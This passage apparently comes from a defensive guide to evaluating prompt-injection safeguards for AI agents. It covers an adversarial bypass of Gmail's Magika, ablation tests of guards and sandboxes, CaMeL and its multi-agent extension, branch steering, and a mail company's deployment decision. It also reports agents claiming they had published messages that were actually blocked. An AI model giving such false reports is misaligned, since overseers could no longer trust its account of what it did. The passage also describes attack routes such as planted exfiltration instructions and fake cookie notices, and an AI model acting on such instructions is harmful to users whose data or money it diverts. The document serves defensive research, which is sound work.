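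The 90% failure rate is for Magika alone. To get a malicious PDF through the whole Gmail system, the researchers had to choose one that popular antivirus programs missed and alter it to deceive older file-type detectors as well as Magika. They also removed the .pdf extension, because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. The file reached another of their accounts and opened normally on an Ubuntu computer. On other systems, the victim might have to restore the extension first. This single demonstration shows that the attack could work, but not how often it would.

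The researchers then looked for a defence. Keeping the weights secret gave some protection. When they built a 10-byte attack on one substitute model and tried it on a separately trained copy, it succeeded only 35% of the time, but an attacker could raise that rate by training more substitutes. Adversarial training against 10-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%.

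The defence they chose scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of the AES encryption algorithm, since more rounds would hide too much from the model. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models without knowing the key had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google deployed this defence in Gmail.

The drop in attack success from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 bytes partly reflects an attacker who no longer has the weights. Someone who obtained the weights and the key could still succeed. Malware authors also have little reason to limit themselves to 50 bytes, since nobody looks at a file's comments. The researchers aimed only to make Magika harder to attack than the rest of the system.

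### Testing with each safeguard on and off

To find out what each safeguard contributes, a tester runs the same tasks and attacks with every combination of safeguards on or off. Two safeguards give four combinations, and three give eight. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) did this in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* for a coding agent that sometimes has to upload a report.

One safeguard, the guard, checks each action the model proposes, including the destination of any upload. The other, a sandbox, blocks changes to protected files and cuts off the network. Since the sandbox also stops legitimate uploads, some combinations add a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends whatever the guard approves. Each row below covers 36 runs with an attack and 24 without:

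| Safeguards | Runs with harm | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, plus a check for secrets | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone blocked every attack, but it also blocked every task that needed the network. The guard and mediator made those tasks possible again but let attackers send data out. They planted an instruction for the agent to include a secret in a request to the approved service. The guard approved the destination, and the mediator delivered the secret. The last row adds a check that blocks any upload containing a complete line from the secret file, but one attack sent the secret value without the rest of its line. The experiment used one small set of tasks and one model, and both harmful runs in the last row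 came from the same task. Still, it shows that a combination of safeguards can let through attacks that one of them would stop alone.

Singh and Srinivasa counted harm by checking what reached the receiving service and which files had changed. The agent's own reports would have misled them. In a smaller experiment, a strict rule blocked four uploads, and each time the agent reported that it had published the message. Two of those uploads were legitimate, but the rule rejected them because the agent had written a line break in a different notation. A rule that accepted both notations let the legitimate messages through and still blocked the attacks.

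A malfunction can also look like a successful defence. In another experiment, 12 of 80 runs gave no valid result because a language model acting as a judge ran out of tokens for its answer, and the system blocked the action by default. Counting those runs as successful defences would have made the judge look more effective than it was.

A tester should therefore record false alarms for every combination, along with the rates of attack success and task completion. *MetaPermit* (2026) also reports how often an agent both resists the attack and finishes the user's task.

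False alarms can outnumber the hijacks a filter prevents. Suppose the mail company receives 50,000 genuine messages a year, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of them while stopping 95% of the messages that would hijack the agent. The filter prevents about 1.9 hijacks a year and blocks 500 genuine messages. Blocking that many may be acceptable if an employee can release a blocked message in a minute, but not if customers' orders disappear.

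Real filters can disrupt ordinary tasks far more. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. Two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but on GPT-4o-mini 28% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could rewrite them.

### How CaMeL limits an agent

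Restricting an agent's permissions can stop an attack even if the model doesn't recognise it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks by running an agent on seL4, a verified operating system kernel. Attacks succeeded 46–49% of the time when the agent could call every function, and 6–7% of the time when seL4 blocked the functions it didn't need. The model saw the same prompt and list of functions in both cases. A hijacked model could still request a blocked function, but the system would not run it.

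This doesn't help if the user's task requires the dangerous function, as when a mail agent has to send mail. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, also controls which data can reach each function. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

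1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, here an email address.
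4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits these labels.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that checks the labels. Since the address came from an untrusted email, the policy sends the reminder only if the address is on a trusted list, and otherwise asks the user.

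If the email contains an order to forward the whole inbox, the order never reaches the planning model, and the program has no line that forwards anything. CaMeL fixes the structure of the command before outside data arrives, as a parameterised query does. The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which is why CaMeL needs the policy in step 5.

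An extension, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), can reject some bad plans before they start. It translates the program into a mathematical model and checks it against rules that cover the whole plan, such as requiring the agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the planning model receives an example of the violation and can try again.

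### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests by others found much larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective defence overall, but on four of their five models it reduced performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defence did. The models and the software connecting CaMeL to the benchmark differed between tests, so no single figure describes how much it reduces task completion. In the tests behind *MetaPermit*, CaMeL's programs often retrieved the right information but ended before the step the user had asked for.

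*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) separates the effect of planning in advance from that of the policies. CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of banking tasks on two models with the policies off, and 37.5% on both with them on. Across the two models, only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the policies, and none with them. In about two thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in the plan. On these tasks, planning in advance gave most of the protection, while the policies caused most of the loss in task completion. But the attacks were fixed, and an attacker who knew the policies were off could target the data instead.

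Agents that operate a screen lose more performance, because the planning model can't see the screen and has to write instructions for everything that might appear on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that its protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. The coordinator got the details from a database agent and passed the summary to a third agent, which could send messages. An attacker's instruction in the database ended up in the summary. The third agent treated everything from the coordinator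 as a trusted request, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Multi-CaMeL, their extension, sends the request and the data separately. The third agent's planning model receives only a request to send the supplied content, and the interpreter rejects any request whose wording depends on a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL.

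The averages hide large differences between models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Even with no successes in 949 attacks, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 0.3%, so any claim of a much lower rate has to be based on the system's design.

On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by only another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered the rate by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

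### Attacks that remain possible

An attacker who can't add steps to an agent's plan may still influence which of the planned steps the agent carries out. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, a plan for using a website might include closing any cookie notice that appears. If the attacker puts a fake notice in an advertisement, the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site while still following its plan. Policies for such agents are hard to write because the same click command can close a notice or delete a file.

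CaMeL also can't tell whether a document's contents are true. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill using the details in a file, and an attacker has replaced the file, the agent may pay the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that this happened in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs of an agent similar to CaMeL, its only failures. CaMeL's developers place such cases outside its threat model. Vague requests also weaken filters. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4o-mini got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time when users left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 17.3% when users specified everything.

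For the mail company, the most important gap is that the quarantined model can still write altered payment details into a summary, and no policy on sending mail will stop an employee from using them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn that a summary can also pass a planted instruction on to the person reading it. They add that CaMeL trusts the user's request, which could include text that a fraudster persuaded the user to paste. Information can also leak indirectly. If a secret number determines how many times a program visits a web page, the page's owner can learn the number by counting visits.

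The interpreter may contain errors. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes cases in which CaMeL's interpreter labels a value as trusted although untrusted data helped determine it. Multi-CaMeL builds on the same interpreter and inherits this flaw.

### Why success rates can't be multiplied

Suppose the mail company adds a filter that misses 10% of hostile messages. Since 0.2% of hostile messages hijack the unprotected agent, it is tempting to multiply the two figures and expect 0.02%. That is correct only if the messages that hijack the agent are no better than others at passing the filter. The general formula is

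P(hijack) = P(filter misses the message) × P(message hijacks the agent, given that the filter missed it)

Of 10,000 hostile messages, the filter misses 1,000, and 20 of the 10,000 would hijack the agent if they reached it. If 2 of those 20 are among the 1,000 missed, the whole system's hijack rate is 0.02%. If 15 are, the rate is 0.15%, and if all 20 are, the filter adds no protection. A skilled attacker writes messages that both evade the filter and hijack the agent, such as an order phrased as a routine office note, so the true rate is likely to be above 0.02%.

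One attack often defeats several safeguards. The altered PDF got past Gmail's signature check and two kinds of file-type detector. Foerster and colleagues tried to stop branch steering by comparing the screen with the web page's code and by asking a second model to check the first. But an attacker could make the screen, the code and the first model's answer all look legitimate by slightly changing an advertisement's pixels.

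If every message has to pass all the safeguards, the combined attack success rate can't be higher than that of the best one. Singh and Srinivasa's mediator was an exception because it gave requests a way around the sandbox. The only way to get a reliable figure is to test the complete system with attacks designed for that combination of safeguards. Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to share a weakness. A message that fools a language model may fool a second one used as a filter, but its wording has no effect on a program that compares a recipient's address with a list.

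### Deciding whether to deploy the mail agent

The mail company has to prevent at least 19 of every 20 hijacks and protect itself against persistent attackers. If each message independently has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 200 messages succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.998^200, or about 33%, which exceeds the 5% the company allows.

The company begins by removing permissions. Suppose that of the 20 successful messages, 13 made the agent send data to an outsider, 2 made it delete a message, 1 made it change a setting and 4 made it alter payment details. The agent's job is to summarise messages and forward them to colleagues, so the company removes its functions for deleting messages and changing settings. It also adds a program that lets the agent send mail only to addresses on the staff list. Only the 4 messages that altered payment details would still succeed,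 a rate of 0.04%, or 0.4 hijacks a year, which is still four times the allowance.

The company then has a program remove bank details from every summary, and employees pay only account numbers already on file. Testers have to attack the changed system again, because attackers who can no longer send data out will put more effort into payments. But the testers don't need hundreds of thousands of messages to check the staff list rule, because a programmer can read the code that enforces it or prove that code correct.

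If more than 5% of the agent's ordinary tasks involve writing to outsiders, these limits prevent it from completing the required 95%. The company could then allow these messages with an employee's approval. Tallam and Miller suggest letting the agent read freely, requiring quick confirmation for changes inside the user's own workspace, and requiring strict approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders.

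Approval works only if people pay attention. Suppose the agent asks for approval 20 times each working day, or about 5,000 times a year, and one or two of those requests are hostile. The employee has to catch at least 95% of the hostile requests after approving thousands of harmless ones. Willison warns that people who are asked constantly start saying yes to everything. The company should therefore ask for approval rarely. A program should show the employee the actual recipient and attachment, because a description written by the agent could contain the attacker's words.

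CaMeL would be a poor choice if the company needs 95% of tasks completed, unless tests on the company's own mail gave much better results than the published ones. The company can deploy the agent with the restrictions in place if new tests of the complete system meet all the company's limits. If it wanted the agent to pay invoices from new suppliers without human involvement, the restrictions would prevent this, and it should not deploy the agent for that job.

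### When to test again and what to monitor

A test result applies to one version of the system. The company should repeat the tests when:

- the supplier updates the model, or the company changes its instructions or filters
- the agent gets a new tool, permission or source of data
- users start giving it different or vaguer tasks
- somebody publishes a new kind of attack
- the number of hostile messages rises well above 1,000 a year

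Even a model update that seems to be an improvement needs a new test, because a safeguard's performance depends on the model it is used with. In Ma and colleagues' tests, attacks against PIGuard succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rerunning old attacks quickly reveals whether an update has broken something, but testers also need to write new ones for the changed system.

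Between tests, the company can monitor the agent. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Failed tool calls are especially worth checking because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. An employee who notices repeated failures can block the sender before the 200th message, although a fraudster can send messages from many addresses. The company can also use the logs to check whether the estimate of 1,000 hostile messages is still right.

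Monitoring can't take back an email that the agent has already sent, and it misses errors that look like normal work. *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 30 people who build or manage systems with learned components. Nineteen listed silent failure, where a model gives a wrong answer without warning, among their main problems. Nineteen said they learned of faults from users, and 16 said they learned of them from monitoring tools.

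A year without a hijack is also weak evidence that the system meets the 0.01% limit. At 1,000 hostile messages a year, it would take 30 years without a hijack to support that limit by monitoring alone, and the agent and its attackers would change in that time.
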